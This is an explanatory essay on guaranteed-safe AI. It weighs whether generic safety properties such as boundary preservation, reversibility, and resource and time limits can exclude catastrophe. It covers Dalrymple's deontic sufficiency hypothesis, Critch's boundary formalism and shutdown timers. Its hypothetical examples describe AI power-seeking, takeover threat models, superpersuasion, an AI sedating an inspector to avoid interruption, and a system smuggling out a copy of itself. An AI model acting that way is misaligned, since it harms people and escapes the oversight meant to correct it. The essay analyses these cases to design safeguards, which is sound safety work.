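# Whether a few generic safety properties can rule out AI catastrophes

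## The question and the ideas needed to state it

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of approaches to AI safety in which engineers prove, relative to a mathematical model of the world, that an AI system meets a written safety specification. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, named the family and described its common structure. They object that current practice relies on testing, which misses problems. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. They want AI to become safer in the way civil engineering did. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

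The idea has official backing. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes guaranteed safety by design among its research areas. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into its *Safeguarded AI* programme, which now concentrates on proof tools and cybersecurity. In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the programme's director, Nora Ammann, expects that as AI does more of the search for proofs, trust will come to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people still have to read and judge.

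A specification could consist of a short list of properties that make sense in any setting: leave people's boundaries intact, keep effects reversible, and stay within limits on resources and time. If such a list excluded every catastrophe, engineers could write it once and apply it to power grids, laboratories and household robots, and each new system would take less work to verify than the last. Otherwise, someone has to work out what could go wrong in each new use, and may miss something.

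### What a proof covers

A guaranteed-safe system has three parts besides the AI. The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification consists of one or more safety properties and states mathematically which effects or behaviours are acceptable. Unlike a goal, it can be satisfied completely, after which pushing further brings no benefit. The verifier checks that the specification holds in the world model, using a proof or a sound bound on a probability. The AI's outputs reach the world only after they pass this check.

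Suppose an AI system controls the cooling of a chocolate warehouse. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Ammann's earlier defence of the approach, includes an example of a guarantee that would suit this system, namely that the temperature has at most a 1% chance of exceeding 15 °C during operation. The world model relates compressor power, weather and open doors to the temperature inside. Nobody can reliably estimate the probabilities of when staff will prop a door open, so the modellers allow every pattern of opening up to some limit and require the guarantee to hold for each one. Uncertainty to which the modeller attaches no probabilities is called Knightian uncertainty.

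Engineers also model a wider range of temperatures than can really occur. If the real extremes are −5 and 35 °C, their model might allow anything from −15 to 45 °C. Such a model is called a sound overapproximation because it includes everything that could really happen, so whatever they prove safe in it is safe in reality. It doesn't have to predict the exact temperature on a given afternoon, as long as its range includes that temperature.

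If the same control program also operates the door locks, it can keep the chocolate cold by locking the doors, which let in warm air. The program can pass verification even if it locks a worker inside. The proof is correct, but the specification covered only temperature and left out the worker's safety. Such omissions matter more as the system gets better at planning, because a capable planner searches more widely for ways to meet the stated requirement. Dalrymple and colleagues make the related point that a measurable proxy for harm may track harm well in ordinary conditions but stop tracking it once a system optimises against the proxy.

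Software that engineers have already verified has the same weakness. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes how a programmer tested a compression program with machine-generated inputs. The program came with a correctness proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Over 105 million runs, the program's own code produced no memory errors, but the tests found two bugs outside what the proofs covered. One was a memory overflow in the runtime, the supporting software assumed correct in the proofs. The other let an attacker stall the program and resulted from a missing specification.

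### Candidates for a short list

The 15 °C limit is a deployment-specific property because it suits a chocolate warehouse but would be useless for a surgical robot. A generic property is one whose wording does not depend on the domain. Several candidates recur in the literature, and each has a familiar counterpart in how people deal with one another.

Boundary preservation forbids a system from crossing, without consent, the separation between a living being or group and its surroundings. A neighbour, for example, may ring the bell but not climb in through the window. Reversibility requires that people be able to undo whatever the system does, so a tenant may paint the walls but not knock one down. Keeping side effects small means keeping the world close to the course it would have taken had the system done nothing. A plumber who comes to mend a tap should leave the furniture where it was.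 Reversibility differs from small side effects because an effect can be large but reversible, such as painting every house in town, or small but irreversible, such as breaking an heirloom.

Limits on resources and power cap the money, energy, computing capacity or authority that a system may acquire. Limits on duration end the system's activity at a fixed time unless people renew it.

David Dalrymple, who launched the ARIA programme and now advises it, combined several of these in *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them* (2023). His design has a shutdown timer, a penalty for departing from the course the world would take if no powerful AI acted, and a requirement not to violate the natural boundaries of humans. Some limits are easier to achieve than others. For example, Dalrymple and colleagues say that making AI hardware that provably works only in one place, or only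 for a set time, needs no complex specification.

### Coverage and feasibility

Any list of safety properties has to pass two tests, and stating them requires a few terms. A trajectory is a whole history of the world over some period, including everything the system does. Dalrymple's *A list of core AI safety problems* recommends judging trajectories instead of end states, because otherwise a good enough ending could excuse any means. Dalrymple's *AI Neorealism* (2022) defines a catastrophe as an event "from which Earth-originating life could never recover".

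Coverage is the degree to which satisfying every property in a set rules out catastrophic outcomes. Under the strict test, no catastrophic trajectory satisfies all the properties. A weaker and more realistic test allows such trajectories if they are very improbable.

Feasibility is the requirement that some useful course of action satisfy all the properties at once. A course of action is useful in the warehouse example if it keeps the chocolate cold, and in the most ambitious schemes if it accomplishes a task large enough to reduce the danger from other people's AI.

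Each test is trivial without the other. A system that does nothing may pass the coverage test, since it crosses no boundary, spends nothing and leaves nothing to undo. But inaction is not always safe, and switching off a self-driving car's controller on a motorway could easily cause a crash. An empty list of properties passes the feasibility test because it forbids nothing, but it also excludes no catastrophe. Each property that engineers add removes trajectories from the permitted set, so it can never make strict coverage harder to achieve or feasibility easier. The dispute is over whether a short generic list can exclude every catastrophe and still permit useful work.

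### The risk that no proof reaches

Simple arithmetic shows why coverage deserves so much attention. Every catastrophe happens either in a trajectory where some listed property failed or in one where all of them held. The first kind of trajectory cannot be more probable than the failure of a property, with or without a catastrophe. Therefore:

P(catastrophe) ≤ P(some property fails) + P(catastrophe while all properties hold)

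The verifier's task is to bound the first term. It can do this by bounding the failure probability of each property separately and adding the bounds, whether or not the failures are independent. The second term is never larger than the residual risk, which is the probability of catastrophe given that every listed property holds. If the properties almost never fail, the second term and the residual risk are nearly equal.

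Suppose, purely for illustration, that the list has five properties and the verifier proves that each fails at most once in 10,000. The first term is then at most 0.05%. If the residual risk is 1%, the total bound is 1.05%, and about 95% of that comes from the residual risk, which the proofs don't cover. Proving failure bounds a hundred times lower for every property would reduce the total only to 1.0005%. Cutting the residual risk to 0.1%, with the original proofs, would reduce it to 0.15%.

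The verifier could bound the residual risk as well only if somebody defined catastrophe in the terms of the world model, and anyone who could do that would simply put "no catastrophe" on the list and drop the other properties. Dalrymple does want to specify the absence of a catastrophe, and *A list of core AI safety problems* concedes that this is hard, mainly because it means connecting high-level human concepts to the physical mechanisms through which an AI system acts. Generic properties are attractive because they look easier to write down than catastrophe itself. But relying on them requires an extra claim, that satisfying them is enough to rule out catastrophe, and the support for that claim has to come from somewhere other than the verifier.

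The first term, 1 in 10,000, is true in the world model, but the model may be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model errs with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that provably meets its specification over n steps will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε at 1 in 100,000 and a plan of 1,000 steps, that is about 99%, so model error could add roughly another 1 in 100 and nearly double the total in the example. A better list of properties would not reduce this added risk, but shorter plans would, which is one reason people who build such systems like limits on duration.

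*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) examined assessments of the danger from particle-physics experiments and concluded that any such assessment gives the probability of disaster only on the assumption that its main argument is correct. When the calculated probability is tiny and the stakes are enormous, the chance of a flaw in the argument can easily outweigh the calculated figure. The argument for a guaranteed-safe design likewise assumes that the model is sound and that the list of safety properties is complete, and a very small probability from the verifier is little evidence of either.

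### Five kinds of catastrophe to test a list against

Coverage is hard to discuss in the abstract, so it helps to have definite catastrophes to try against each list. *AI Neorealism*, which Dalrymple posted in December 2022, contains a convenient set of five:

- Misuse: an AI system helps a person or group to destroy the world, or to take it over permanently and lock in their own values. The system may do no more than answer questions, or it may faithfully carry out its user's intentions.
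- Power-seeking: an AI system destroys the world or seizes it on its own account, using advanced means of force. It may have pursued a badly written objective to the letter, or training may have left it with a goal that nobody intended.
- Economic squeeze: AI systems gradually acquire nearly all the means of production through transactions that are each innocent, until people have little say in how anyone uses resources and little influence over the future.
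- Superpersuasion: an AI system produces stimuli that reliably make people adopt its goals, whatever those happen to be. Many systems together might do this by slowly shaping a new human culture.
- Security dilemma: new weapons favour the attacker, and military AIs cannot make one another believable promises. Each side then has reason to strike first, and retaliation escalates until nothing is left to save.

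Two details in the original suggest that these cases may be hard to rule out with a short list of safety properties. Dalrymple thought that a single AI agent might carry out the economic squeeze, especially if its makers had succeeded in training it not to use force against humans. That agent would be following a safety rule the whole time. He also attributed the lack of believable promises in the security dilemma partly to corrigibility, the readiness of an AI to let people correct it or shut it down. Most safety researchers regard corrigibility as a virtue, but an AI cannot make a binding promise if its owners can later overrule it.

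Another advantage of the set is that it comes from Dalrymple, a leading proponent of generic properties, so nobody can object that a critic picked the cases to embarrass the idea. He did not offer the five as exhaustive. In the same post he preferred to avoid enumerating failures and to assume something close to the worst about whatever training produces. A list of properties must stop all five to pass the coverage test, but it could do so and still miss other failures.

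There are three camps on whether any short list can pass both tests. Dalrymple's deontic sufficiency hypothesis is the conjecture that some set of constraints, understandable to people and feasible for a system to meet, would make existential safety highly probable. He bases much of his optimism on efforts to formalise boundaries. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a scale of specifications, from none at all to one that encodes everything people might want, and hold that the right specification depends on the domain and context. This view favours writing properties for each deployment. Dalrymple is a lead author of this work too, so the first two camps overlap. A contributor to the discussion *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis* doubts that any finite set of rules would ensure existential safety, and thinks that a system that merely followed such rules, including "don't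 interfere with others' boundaries", could lead humanity into a dystopia.

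## The case for a short list built on protecting boundaries

Most of the argument for a short list comes from Dalrymple (known online as davidad). His *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022) sets out an early plan for a guaranteed-safe system, in which people and AI systems build the world model together. The plan rests on four hypotheses. The deontic sufficiency hypothesis covers what the specification must contain ("deontic" means concerning what is forbidden or required). Dalrymple now calls the plan largely outdated, but later defences of the short list still quote the hypothesis as he worded it there.

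### What the hypothesis claims

Dalrymple conjectures that there exists a "human-understandable set of features of finite trajectories" in the world model, each taking values in (−∞, 0]. If every feature is close to zero, people should have good grounds for thinking existential safety highly probable. And "saturating them at 0", which means bringing every feature to exactly zero, is feasible with high probability using "scientifically-accessible technologies". If f₁ to fₖ are the features and τ is a trajectory, the claims are roughly:

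Coverage: P(no catastrophe | every fᵢ(τ) ≥ −ε) ≥ 1 − δ

Feasibility: P(every fᵢ(τ) = 0 | policy π) ≥ 1 − η, for some policy π that people could actually build

Here ε, δ and η are small positive numbers, and δ is an upper bound on the residual risk. Because the world model contains Knightian uncertainty, both claims must hold for every probability distribution the model allows.

A feature is a score for a stretch of history. One feature might be minus the number of people the system injures in ten years. The highest possible score is zero, which means no injuries, and there is no lower limit, so a massacre scores worse than a bad accident. Since the stretch is finite, no feature can depend on what happens afterwards. If the system starts something in year nine that kills people in year twelve, some feature has to reflect it before year ten ends.

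The features must also be understandable, though Dalrymple doesn't require them to be few. He expects the safety property to be a conjunction of many others, and he thinks people can cope with long formal texts. Google's codebase has several billion lines, and by his account at least three people have reviewed each one. AI assistants could help, but people would still need to understand the formal text itself, not just an assistant's explanation of it. So the hypothesis could be true even if every adequate specification ran to thousands of pages. The idea of a short list depends on a further conjecture, that the compact concept of boundaries can express most of what the safety property must cover.

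Feasibility requires that a policy can bring the features to exactly zero, but safety has to follow even when they are only near zero. This leaves a safety margin, so small failures shouldn't be fatal. People have to judge whether "near zero" is safe, and Dalrymple asks only for reasonable confidence in that judgement.

Dalrymple qualifies the feasibility claim in a footnote. For a fixed period after deployment, while the system builds planetary-scale infrastructure, only the effect of its own actions on the features would count. Without that exemption, a murder anywhere on Earth would count as a failure on the first day. After that period, the features apply to the whole world, including what people and other AI systems do. The hypothesis is therefore more ambitious than a rule that the system itself should do no harm, because it also requires someone or something to prevent harm by others.

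### Why safety might need so little

Chris Lakin, who organised workshops on boundaries and AI safety, gives the simplest argument in *Safety First* (Lakin, 2024), which is that avoiding ruin may be separable from getting everything people want, and is probably easier. Lakin quotes an example of Dalrymple's, in which someone who knows nothing about music can still protect your hearing by keeping the sound below 80 decibels. The example works because loudness accounts for so much hearing damage, but nobody has shown that human extinction has a comparably simple measure. The account Lakin quotes describes Dalrymple as optimistic about finding requirements that would keep people safe for a few weeks, until something better turns up, but warns that relying on a partial solution for decades could be risky.

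Dalrymple puts the same thought as a chain of implications, in which Q is the safety property:

All Principles That Human CEV Would Endorse ⇒ Q ⇒ Don't Kill Everyone

CEV stands for coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought for longer. The chain runs from full ethics to bare survival, with what Dalrymple calls a "vast moral gulf" between them. Q can be anywhere in that gulf, so nobody has to locate it precisely. It only has to imply safety, and it may forbid many harmless things as long as it forbids the fatal ones. Dalrymple also wants it to guarantee a minimum of good, such as enough resources for everyone to keep at least their previous standard of living. He contrasts this with the computer scientist Stuart Russell's proposals, in which machines learn people's preferences. Dalrymple thinks that getting through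 the present stage does not require loading much of human values into a machine.

He argues that laws have worked historically. Societies drew increasingly formal lines around what counts as definitely bad, and he thinks this did a lot to reduce bad things overall. This precedent is fair support for formal rules but weak support for a short list, because statutes fill many volumes, courts interpret them, and legislatures amend them after somebody finds a loophole. Most people bound by these laws would also disapprove of murder without them. An AI system that searched hard for loopholes might do irreparable damage before anyone could amend its specification.

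A commenter on *Safety First* suggested that a manual on how not to kill the orangutans in a zoo would probably run to a few hundred pages at most, and that much of it would also apply to other primates, including humans. Such a manual would be far shorter than everything people have written about how to live well, and short enough to fit in a mathematical framework. But most of it would presumably cover food, temperature and company, which keepers have to provide and which a list of prohibitions would leave out. The commenter also doubted that the brevity mattered, because language models have already been trained on terabytes of text about what people like and dislike. Developers could simply tell an AI not to do anything its language model predicts people would object to. The commenter granted that this instruction alone would probably not be enough against a system optimising hard.

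### What a boundary is

Dalrymple's optimism comes largely from work by Andrew Critch and Scott Garrabrant, who study the theory of agents. A cell membrane, a garden fence and a national border are all boundaries in their sense. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022), Critch tries to define what these have in common.

Critch divides the world at each moment into an environment E, a living system's interior V (for "viscera") and the boundary between them. The boundary has an active part A, which the interior mostly controls, and a passive part P, which the environment mostly controls. For a person, A covers speech and movement, and P covers the senses. The interior and the boundary together make decisions that keep this arrangement going. Critch compares the scheme to Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, which describe an agent and its environment as two sets of options that together determine what happens.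 His scheme adds time and splits the agent into boundary and interior.

A perfect boundary is what statisticians call a Markov blanket, a set of variables that screens off one side from the other. Real boundaries leak, and Critch measures the leaks. With a prime marking the value at the next moment:

Infiltration = Agg I(V′, A′ ; E | V, A, P)

Exfiltration = Agg I(P′, E′ ; V | A, P, E)

I(X ; Y | Z) is conditional mutual information. It measures, in bits, how much learning Y improves a prediction of X for someone who already knows Z. Agg combines the values from all moments, for instance by averaging them or taking the largest. Infiltration is influence that reaches a person without passing through the senses. Exfiltration is information that leaves a person without passing through speech or movement, as in mind-reading.

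Suppose a shop sign shows "open" or "closed" at random each minute. A passer-by's eyes register the sign a minute later, and after another minute the passer-by believes what the eyes registered. The passer-by always says what they believed a minute earlier. Someone who knows the current V, A and P can then predict the next belief and the next utterance perfectly. Seeing the sign wouldn't improve the prediction, so infiltration is 0 bits. If an implant instead copies the sign straight into the passer-by's beliefs, someone who knows only V, A and P has a 50% chance of predicting the next belief, while someone who also sees the sign can predict it with certainty. Infiltration is then 1 bit. If the implant takes over at random in one minute out of ten, and the eyes work normally otherwise, infiltration falls to about 0.05 bits.

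The score depends heavily on the choice of Agg. An implant that took over completely for one known minute out of a thousand would score 1 bit if Agg were the maximum but only 0.001 bits if it were the average. Killing a person takes a moment, so a specification that averaged over years could give it a score near zero.

In the case without the implant, the sign completely controls what the passer-by believes, but infiltration is still zero because the influence arrives through the eyes. Lakin's *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing "safety"* (2024) prompted several difficult questions about such cases, and Dalrymple answered them with a definition that compares two models of a person. One model lets influence pass only through the usual channels, and the other also allows short cuts across the boundary. A system pierces the boundary if its actions increase the restricted model's prediction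 error relative to the freer model's. When error is measured in bits of surprise and the restricted model is as good as it can be, the inward part of the gap between the two errors equals Critch's infiltration. Dalrymple seems to have in mind a fixed model of an ordinary person, which can't predict better than the best restricted model, so his test should catch at least as much as Critch's measure.

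By this test, ordinary speech does not pierce a boundary, but a sound that damages the listener does. Encasing someone's house in concrete while they are inside probably counts, since people can normally walk out into the street. Withholding a cure from a dying person does not count, because failing to help is not an effect of the system's actions. Destroying all of someone's food without touching them "almost surely" doesn't count either. To address this, Dalrymple would add a few positive goals to the specification, such as clean water, food and a breathable atmosphere. He calls advertising a weak point in the concept and says that preventing psychological harm, including superpersuasion, needs additional criteria.

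Some boundary crossings are welcome. Critch imagines two single-celled organisms, Alex and Bailey, that open up to exchange DNA. If each opens up as a result of its own decision process, their boundaries are crossed but not violated. Any use of boundaries to protect people will need a similar allowance for consent.

### Why boundaries might be the right concept

Proponents expect boundaries to be a natural abstraction, a concept that very different minds would arrive at because of how the world is structured. Critch defines boundaries using only information and causation, so a machine would not need to share human tastes to understand them. He suspects that colonies of living things tend to develop standard ways of respecting one another's boundaries, and that agents with otherwise different preferences can use respect for boundaries as a focal point in bargaining. He also points to the Belmont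 Report, the American code of research ethics, which requires scientists to respect the autonomy of their human subjects. He regards science as a kind of superhuman intelligence, so he sees the code as a precedent for how such an intelligence should treat people.

Lakin's *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023) collects more statements of this kind. Critch wants to treat boundaries as more fundamental than preferences, and he thinks respect for boundaries is probably a normal value even among civilisations that never meet but can reason about one another. Dalrymple liked "defend the boundaries of existing sentient beings" as a target because he found it far less ambitious and idiosyncratic than "human values", and less unnatural than corrigibility.

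The support for all this is thin so far. Critch labelled his claim about colonies as speculation, though he thought there was a theorem to find. A commenter on the compilation cited a mathematical result that sparse couplings, a formal counterpart of boundaries, are ubiquitous in complex systems. That is some evidence that boundaries are not just a human invention, but if they are everywhere, somebody still has to specify which ones matter. An AI system would also have to find them, and in *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, Lakin suggests that it could use causal discovery, which infers from data what influences what. He recalled that a researcher in the field answered roughly "yeah possibly" when he asked whether this could pick out agents in the real world.

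People also move, so if the variables in the world model describe regions of space, the variables that represent a person change as they walk, and the Markov blanket has to change with them. Dalrymple answers that boundaries divide an abstract causal model, not physical space, which leaves whoever builds that model to track people.

One critic of Lakin's post thought that no reasonably precise definition could succeed. The critic expected that any proposed membrane would either leave easy ways to torture or destroy a person without piercing it, or be so wide that people pierce one another's all the time. Another commenter replied that nobody had shown this for every possible definition. Dalrymple's own list of cases partly supports the critic, since starvation is an easy way to destroy a person that the test doesn't catch. The version of the short list worth defending therefore adds some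 basic provisions to boundaries.

### What Dalrymple asks of boundaries

In February 2024, Lakin asked Dalrymple whose boundaries he meant (*What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, Lakin and Dalrymple, 2024). Dalrymple agreed that he meant those of moral patients, the beings whose welfare matters for its own sake. This covers humans above all, but also, to some degree, the boundaries of plants and animals, and perhaps those of nations and institutions. He agreed that finding and protecting these boundaries would achieve much, but not all, of what "safety" ought to mean. Clean air, clean water and "a tractably small set of other desiderata" would need their own specifications.

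Dalrymple ultimately wants to formalise rules against harming people, disrespecting their autonomy and, most ambitiously, excluding them from cooperation, a division he took from the philosopher Garrett Cullity. Lakin could not see how boundaries would help with cooperation. Dalrymple suggested using them to identify the humans in a world model, then defining a game in which those humans count as players, even if the AI system can predict them so well that it would otherwise treat them as part of the environment. He added that he had not thought much about it.

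The formalism assumes a single clock for the whole world, with discrete steps, which Dalrymple called clearly inadequate. He would prefer an ordering that records only which events can influence which others. Critch hopes for "boundary protocols" that would specify how agents may open their boundaries to each other. Dalrymple considered that idea strictly superior to his own but did not see how to fill in the details.

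The comments make the question of whose boundaries count look harder. One reader asked when a foetus acquires a boundary, whether euthanasia always violates one, and how much alcohol a host may serve before violating one. The same reader suggested that communities might have to choose some boundaries by preference, as they already do with property lines, and thought this would help because a system could then follow existing law. Choosing boundaries this way would also make the safety property less generic, since the protected boundaries could differ between countries even if the wording stayed the same.

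Dalrymple's clearest example of what boundaries would leave out is cancer, which he discusses in a passage from Charbel-Raphaël and Gabin's 2023 explanation of the plan, quoted by Lakin. His system probably could not prevent cancer deaths, because a tumour grows inside the Markov blanket and treating it would conflict with preserving the boundary. It could prevent deaths from violence and pandemics, which come from outside. Those threats matter more for existential safety, since wars and pandemics might end humanity and cancer will not.

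The example is a problem for the chain of implications, however. The principles that humanity would endorse on reflection surely permit curing cancer, so if Q (strict boundary preservation) forbids it, those principles do not imply Q. The argument for coverage is unaffected, because safety requires only that Q imply survival. But unless Q allows for consent, it would prohibit some things that people have good reason to want.

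The pandemic half is also less straightforward than it looks. A commenter on Lakin's post observed that cells generally let viruses in, much as they let in nutrients, rather than being broken into. The commenter could not distinguish viruses from nutrients without appealing to what the cell prefers. The same problem arises for a person who inhales a virus and eats a sandwich. Whoever writes the specification has to decide that food is normal traffic across the boundary and the virus is not, because Critch's formulas don't specify which is which.

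### The night watchman

Stopping violence and pandemics requires a system that acts on other people's behaviour. Dalrymple described one in August 2022, in posts that Lakin's *Boundaries for formalizing a bare bones morality* (2023) reproduces. The posts propose a "night watchman Singleton", a single AI system with supreme power that guarantees its citizens a basic level of security and does nothing else. Everyone could then have their own AI, since the watchman would prevent them from going to war. In 2023 Dalrymple added that the watchman must be able to threaten force credibly, though perhaps it should only defend boundaries, including those of aggressors.

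He also gave it an objective. If bᵢ measures violations of citizen i's boundaries and rᵢ measures any shortfall in that citizen's access to basic natural resources, both at most zero, the watchman maximises:

U = min over all citizens i of min(bᵢ, rᵢ)

U depends only on the worst-treated citizen, so the watchman cannot justify harming one person by benefiting a million others. Like the features in the hypothesis, U cannot exceed zero. Oddly, if one citizen suffers a violation that the watchman can't prevent, U no longer gives it any reason to protect the others from equally bad or milder violations. Lakin endorsed the rest of the approach but disagreed with giving an AI system the task of minimising violations.

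Dalrymple credits the phrase to the philosopher Robert Nozick, whose *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) defended a minimal state. Essential Scholars' *Essential Nozick* (2023) quotes Nozick describing the night-watchman state as limited to "protecting all its citizens against violence, theft, and fraud", enforcing contracts, and so on. Nozick took seriously the objection that even this state appears redistributive, because it protects everyone, including people who have not paid for it. An AI watchman would face a similar objection, because it would have to obtain resources, surveillance and a monopoly on force without violating the boundaries it exists to defend.

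Dalrymple himself saw another danger. If one very powerful system enforces a specification that covers the whole world, safety depends on that system never failing. This replaces many separate risks with a single one.

Eric Neyman (2025) later proposed a similar idea in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*. He described a superintelligent system with the narrow job of keeping world peace, perhaps as part of a treaty between the United States and China. He developed the idea independently, then learned that Dalrymple and the researcher Eric Drexler had discussed something very similar in 2022. Neyman assumes that people already know how to build AI systems they can trust, so his proposal is not evidence that a short specification would make an untrusted system safe.

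Neyman's night watchman proposal shows how a minimal list grows when someone fills in the details. The watchman must first prevent invasions and large-scale bioterrorism. It must also stop anyone from building a rival superintelligence, block premature claims to outer space, prevent authoritarian governments from entrenching themselves with AI, and police underhanded negotiating tactics. One commenter complained that the proposal smuggled in duties well beyond those of a night watchman. Another asked what the watchman should do if China sent police officers to Taiwan to arrest people. Neyman expects the great powers to settle such questions by compromise, with something like a court for unclear cases. Lakin commented in July 2025 that the proposal was related to the work on boundaries and the deontic sufficiency hypothesis.

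### How Dalrymple's view has changed

In an interview that November, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said his programme had turned to proof tools because frontier AI had advanced faster than expected, which made specialised AI systems a poorer investment. ARIA's belief in the programme's vision had not changed. By the end of April 2026, he had handed the programme over to Ammann after almost three years in charge (ARIA, 2026).

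The larger change is in Dalrymple's view of what AI systems learn without anyone specifying it. He now believes that at some point between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, language models learned a natural abstraction of what it means to be good, whereas earlier models had only mirrored human values. From about 2016 to 2023, he took game-playing systems such as AlphaZero as strong evidence that a machine could be a brilliant strategist without any moral competence. He still thinks this is possible. But he now argues that the most efficient way to become a good strategist involves learning and correcting practically every human concept, which makes alignment much easier than he had thought.

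His opponent in *Is there a natural abstraction of good?* objected that human morals fail badly outside familiar situations, and that a real discovery of goodness ought to help settle what a better constitution would look like or how to handle extreme concentrations of power. Dalrymple agreed that most people have not grasped the abstraction and did not claim to have fully grasped it himself. In *LLM alignment, ethical and mathematical realism*, a dialogue with tutor vals, he recalled that about 14 years earlier he had dismissed AI risk because he believed in a "natural attractor in mind-space". He later retracted those comments and is now tempted to reinstate them. In The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Alignment with Awakening*, he put his current probability of an AI catastrophe at 5%.

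He proposed the deontic sufficiency hypothesis when he expected capable systems to have no moral competence unless people specified it. He chose boundaries because a machine would need to understand so little to respect them, and he now thinks machines understand far more. The hypothesis therefore matters less to him, but his change of view doesn't affect whether it is true. The case for a short list is most useful to people who share his earlier view and would not trust a system's grasp of goodness without a specification they could check.

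## How boundaries, reversibility, resource limits and time limits are meant to work together

In *A list of core AI safety problems*, Dalrymple combines boundaries with a timer, a cap on the score and a penalty for changing too much. Each part can make up for weaknesses in the others, so a flaw in one makes the design fail only if no other part prevents the resulting harm.

His example of a suitable job is supplying clean water. He doesn't work it out, but a small version helps explain the design. Suppose a town's water has become unsafe, and an AI system has to provide every resident with 50 litres of clean water a day for 90 days.

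### Turning the job into a bounded task

The score needs a highest and a lowest possible value. In the simplest version, it is 1 if every resident gets the water every day and no catastrophe occurs, and 0 otherwise. If the engineers scored the number of litres delivered instead, the system could always raise its score by taking over another river.

The score also has to cover the whole 90 days, including the system's own actions. If it covered only the last day, the system could succeed by driving most of the residents out of town, so that the existing supply was enough for the rest.

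A yes-or-no score still gives the system a reason to seek power, because it can't be certain of success and more power nearly always improves its chances. A plan with a 98% chance of success might reach 99.9% if the system also took over the regional electricity grid and posted guards at the reservoir. Dalrymple therefore caps the score at a reasonable probability of success, such as 98%, so that any further certainty doesn't raise it.

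With only the cap, the modest plan and the power grab would tie at 0.98. The penalty breaks the tie. It grows as the world departs from the status quo, meaning its course without powerful AI. If P is a plan's probability of success, D its departure from the status quo on a scale from 0 to 1, and β the weight of the penalty, one simple way to combine them is:

Score = min(P, 0.98) − β × D

Some invented numbers show how the two parts interact:

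| Plan | P | D |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.60 | 0 |
| Repair the treatment plant | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Repair the plant, seize the grid and post guards | 0.999 | 0.30 |

With the cap, the plain repair scores higher than the power grab for any positive β. Without it, β would have to exceed about 0.07. The cap therefore protects against a penalty that is too weak. It doesn't help if β is above 19, because the penalty is then so strong that doing nothing scores best and the town doesn't get its water.

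If the engineers measure departures from a forecast, the penalty also creates an incentive for the system to make the forecast come true. For example, if the forecast predicts that the residents will go to work as usual, the system would reduce its penalty by preventing a strike, even one unrelated to water.

Dalrymple's remedy is to model human decisions with Knightian uncertainty, which requires the system to do well in the worst case the model allows. The reasoning seems to be that if the system leaves people alone, they do what they would have done without it, so the departure is small in every case. If it steers them towards work, the departure is large in the case where they would otherwise have gone on strike.

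Dalrymple's list does not define "divergence". A commenter asked how he would define it, given that almost anything the system does to achieve its goals will have butterfly effects on the future.

The last part is Dalrymple's shutdown timer. Nothing that happens after the deadline affects the system's score, so the system gains nothing by persuading people to extend the deadline. A shutdown button, by contrast, can give a system a reason to stop people from pressing it, or to get them to press it. The deadline also makes seizing power less useful, because the effort has to raise the score within 90 days.

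The system must also shut down when it reaches its time limit. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (Kolly and Segerie, 2023) describes rewards that turn negative if an agent keeps running past its limit. Suppose the task reward can vary by at most W, and the penalty for failing to shut down is C times W. A policy that stays on with probability q loses qCW on average, and it can earn at most W more task reward than a policy that is certain to shut down. If guaranteed shutdown is possible, the best policy therefore stays on with probability at most 1/C, which is 0.1% when C is 1,000.

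Dalrymple's list has no separate limit on money or energy, but it does limit the complexity of the plans that leave the secure computer, so that a superintelligent system has no room to smuggle out a copy of itself. Kolly and Segerie add limits on where a system may act and what role it may play. They also suggest requiring several policies to agree, as with triple-redundant aircraft controls.

### What each property adds

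Each of the following invented plans for the town violates only the property in the left-hand column.

| Property violated | Harmful plan | Why the other properties allow it |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary preservation | The system slips a mild sedative into an inspector's tea each morning to prevent him from interrupting the supply. | The drug is cheap and wears off by evening, the town carries on as usual, and the doses stop on day 90. |
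| Reversibility | The system pumps a small aquifer on town land so hard that the ground compacts and can never hold as much water again. | The pumping crosses nobody's boundary, stays within budget and ends on time, and daily life goes on as before. |
| Small side effects | The system diverts the river and leaves a busy ferry port dry. | The diversion costs little and touches nobody's body or home. Anyone can restore the river by closing a gate, and the system does so on day 90. |
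| Limits on resources and power | With the council's consent, the system takes control of the regional grid. A single software fault could now black out a million homes. | The council can revoke its consent, the electricity flows as before, and the arrangement expires on day 90. |
| Limits on duration | The system runs the waterworks for 30 years, until nobody in town knows how to run them. | Each day's actions are cheap, welcome and easy to undo, and the town looks much as it would with human operators. |

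These verdicts depend on how the engineers measure each property. If their measure of side effects gave enough weight to future droughts, it would also flag the aquifer plan. The table shows only that each property can help, not that the five together exclude every catastrophe.

### Experiments with harms nobody listed

A generic penalty is useful if it protects things that the designers never thought to mention. Researchers began testing this in toy worlds years before Dalrymple wrote his list. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtracted β × d(s; s′) from an agent's reward at each step. Here s is the current state of the world, s′ is a baseline state for comparison, and d measures how far apart they are. Their measure, relative reachability, is:

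d(s; s′) = (1/N) × Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

N is the number of possible states, and R(s; x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to state x, from 0 (impossible) to 1. If the agent makes 40 out of 100 states unreachable, and all 40 were fully reachable from the baseline, the penalty is 0.4. Breaking a hundred vases therefore gets a larger penalty than breaking one. A simpler test, which checks only whether the agent can get back to the baseline, gives the maximum penalty in both cases.

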